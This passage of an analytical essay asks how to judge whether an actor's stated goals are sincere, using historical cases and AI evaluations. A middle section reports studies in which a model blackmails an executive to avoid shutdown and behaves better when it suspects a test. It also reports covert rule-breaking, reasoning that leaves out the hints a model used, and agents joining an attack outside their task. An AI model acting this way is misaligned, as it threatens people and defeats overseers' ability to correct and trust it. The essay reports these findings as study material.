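In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and became one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Within about two years, it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a greatly expanded weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted the military's responsibility.

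An analyst who classified the Soviet Union's goals from its treaty commitments would have counted it among the states making the world safer. The convention provided no inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it and then break it with little consequence. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

Disbelieving an actor's stated goals can be as dangerous as trusting them. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did end its offensive programme. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat and later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the announcement was a trick. The Soviet programme might have gone ahead anyway, but people inside it could justify their work as keeping up with a rival that had in fact stopped.

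Other reassuring statements are sincere when made but stop being true later. In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre asked France's National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. By the end of 1792 he was demanding the execution of the king, and he then became the best-known leader of the Terror, in which revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. Nothing suggests he was lying in 1791. After that, France went to war, he gained power, and he came to see his opponents as enemies of the revolution.

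Even decades later, historians often can't tell whether a leader lied about his goals or changed his mind. Fidel Castro said in 1959 that he wasn't a communist, then declared himself a Marxist-Leninist in December 1961. Historians still disagree about how much he had hidden and how much he had changed. Better intelligence might have exposed a hidden aim, but it couldn't have revealed one he didn't yet have. The only protection against a change of mind is a limit on what the leader can do afterwards.

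An actor can also be sincere about its goals, stick to them and still increase the danger. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, as part of an effort to share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but in 1974 it used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion. The Canadian and American officials were sincere, so asking about their goals would have revealed nothing to worry about. The useful questions were what else the reactor could do and who would control it in 20 years.

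### What AI models say and what they do

When asked about their goals, most AI models reply that they want to be helpful and avoid harm. That answer is weak evidence of their goals, because developers train models to give it. A model may also have no stable goal to reveal or conceal, so researchers compare what models say with what they do in tests.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 leading models control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. In a variant, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it said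 the situation was probably a test.

The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and the researchers knew of no such case in ordinary use, so the 96 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often a model would blackmail anyone in practice. The difference between 55 and 6.5 per cent is more troubling, because it suggests that a model can behave better when it suspects that somebody is checking. The difference doesn't prove this, since whatever led the model to call a run a test might also have changed its behaviour directly.

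Training can improve a model's test results without showing how it will behave outside tests. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, for example by hiding information or deliberately doing badly. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be being tested, and they found that this awareness itself reduced the misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

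Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but models leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

The Hugging Face attack showed a similar gap outside an invented company. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Different instructions and software could make such break-ins far rarer. Because neither result is the model's "true" character, a record of a model's apparent goals should include its instructions, its tools, and whether it seemed to think it was being tested.

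### Costly actions and past conduct

A statement is better evidence when an insincere actor would find it too expensive to make. An action separates sincere actors from insincere ones if

gain to an insincere actor < cost of the action < gain to a sincere actor

Suppose any state gains 10 from looking peaceful. Peaceful and aggressive states will both give speeches about peace, since a speech requires no sacrifice. Now suppose a state loses 15 by scrapping a class of missiles. A state that wants to end an arms race values the result at 20 and scraps them, while an aggressive state keeps them because it would gain only the 10. Scrapping the missiles is therefore better evidence of peaceful goals than a speech. By the same standard, a company's safety pledge is no better evidence than a speech until keeping it requires a large sacrifice, which is when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

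An actor's sacrifices show how much it cares, but not always what it cares about. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves for their beliefs but attacked nobody else. Spending is also weaker evidence of commitment when the actor is rich, because a superpower can easily spend a sum that would bankrupt a small country.

Past conduct is harder to fake than a speech, and Wolfowicz and colleagues' results for criminal records support using it as evidence. But it shows what an actor did under the limits they faced at the time. Al-Balawi had no record of violence because he had never had the means. A politician who respects the courts while they can remove him may not respect them afterwards. The same worry applies to a model that behaves well while engineers watch it. A clean record is most reassuring if the actor had a real chance to do harm and expected to get away with it.

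### Documents, spending and outside checks

Internal documents can reveal a gap between public and private aims, as they did for the fossil fuel companies that knew about global warming. They can also make harmless plans look sinister. In 1930 the United States approved War Plan Red, which covered a war with the British Empire and included an invasion of Canada. This was routine planning for a remote contingency, and the government had no intention of attacking. It is also a mistake to treat a lack of incriminating documents as proof of innocence, since historians have never found a written order from Hitler for the murder of Europe's Jews.

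Spending is useful evidence of an actor's goals because most large projects need money, buildings and staff. Aum's chemical plant was better evidence of its intentions than its sermons were. But a budget usually shows what an actor could do rather than what it intends, since a laboratory that develops vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that develops weapons. The Soviet government used this overlap to hide its biological weapons programme in a civilian organisation.

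Willingness to accept outside checks is often the best sign that a state or company is sincere about its stated goals. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It later opened its sites and records to international inspectors, who concluded that it had ended the programme. An insincere government would have run a high risk of exposure by allowing that much access.

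Iraq shows that inspections can make a state look either less or more dangerous than it is. In the 1980s it accepted routine inspections of its declared nuclear sites while pursuing a secret weapons programme elsewhere. In the 1990s and early 2000s it obstructed inspectors, and many governments concluded that it was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. They concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, which partly explains the obstruction.

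Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when each would be wrong for a different reason. Analysts can check a defector's testimony, a satellite photograph and a budget against one another. Ten reports that go back to one informant should count as one. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested on a single defector, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had invented his account.

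### The costs of labelling

In the population of 10 million, a police force that treated every alarming speaker as a future killer would wrongly accuse 99,999 people to find 80 real ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do to the people they accuse. Suppose that preventing an attack is worth 10,000 units, that the drawbacks of a conversation with a trained officer, including the person's distress, amount to 2 units, and that those of an arrest amount to 100. Each alarming speaker has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being a future killer, so a measure that always worked would prevent an average of 8 units of harm per person. That would justify a conversation but not an arrest.

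An official who replaces "an attack" with "human extinction" can make almost any measure pass this test, because a large enough loss outweighs any doubt that it will happen. The result then depends on a lone speaker's chance of success, which nobody can measure and a government could set to suit itself.

False accusations can also create the danger they are meant to prevent. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that tools for assessing radicalisation often give every risk factor the same weight, which produces many false alarms and can stigmatise whole communities. McCauley and Moskalenko criticise the US Department of Homeland Security for defining violent extremists in 2015 as people who "support or commit" ideological violence. They estimate that including supporters multiplies the number of enemies by a hundred. They also describe how American Muslim groups opposed an FBI website meant to help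 teachers and students spot extremists, and the FBI then delayed it.

According to McCauley, British parole officers have found it less confrontational to discuss whether violence helps the people a convicted extremist cares about than to dispute his grievances. The man may give up violence while keeping all his opinions. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) similarly recommends promoting non-violent activism. Surveys reported in *Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) gave only mixed support to one objection, the "conveyor belt" theory that activism might lead people on to violence. Willingness to protest legally was related to willingness to break the law or use violence, but distinct from it.

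Labels also discourage people from discussing unpopular ideas. A philosopher who argues that it is wrong to have children, or that a world without suffering creatures would be better than ours, may have spent a career opposing violence. The police understandably took an interest in such views after the Palm Springs bombing. But philosophers who share the premises are often best placed to explain why those premises don't justify killing anyone, and readers drawn to the ideas are more likely to listen to these philosophers than to the FBI. Fear of the label would also make stated goals less useful as a warning sign. If half of the 80 dangerous speakers stopped talking, the police would hear nothing beforehand from 60 of the 100 people who would act.

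Publicity also carries a risk, because an official category with a frightening name can attract people who want to frighten others. Members of networks such as 764 already seem to care more about status than about advancing a doctrine. Researchers need a detailed catalogue of people who wished for human extinction, but it may introduce the idea to someone who hadn't considered it. Leaving out attackers' names and slogans reduces this risk with little downside, but keeping the whole subject secret would prevent outsiders from noticing mistakes like the one about Breivik's manifesto.

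A false label may do the most harm when it is applied to a government. If officials decide that a rival's leaders are fanatics whom no threat can deter, bargaining seems pointless, and it seems prudent to attack before the rival grows stronger. The rival's leaders may only have wanted to survive, but they then have good reason to arm as quickly as possible.

Japan's treatment of Aum after 1995 shows a way to limit some of these drawbacks. In 1997 a government commission refused to outlaw the group because it wasn't convinced that Aum was still enough of a threat. A 1999 law instead lets officials inspect the premises of Aum's successor groups and requires those groups to report on their members and property. Each surveillance order lasts up to three years, and the authorities have to make the case again to renew it.
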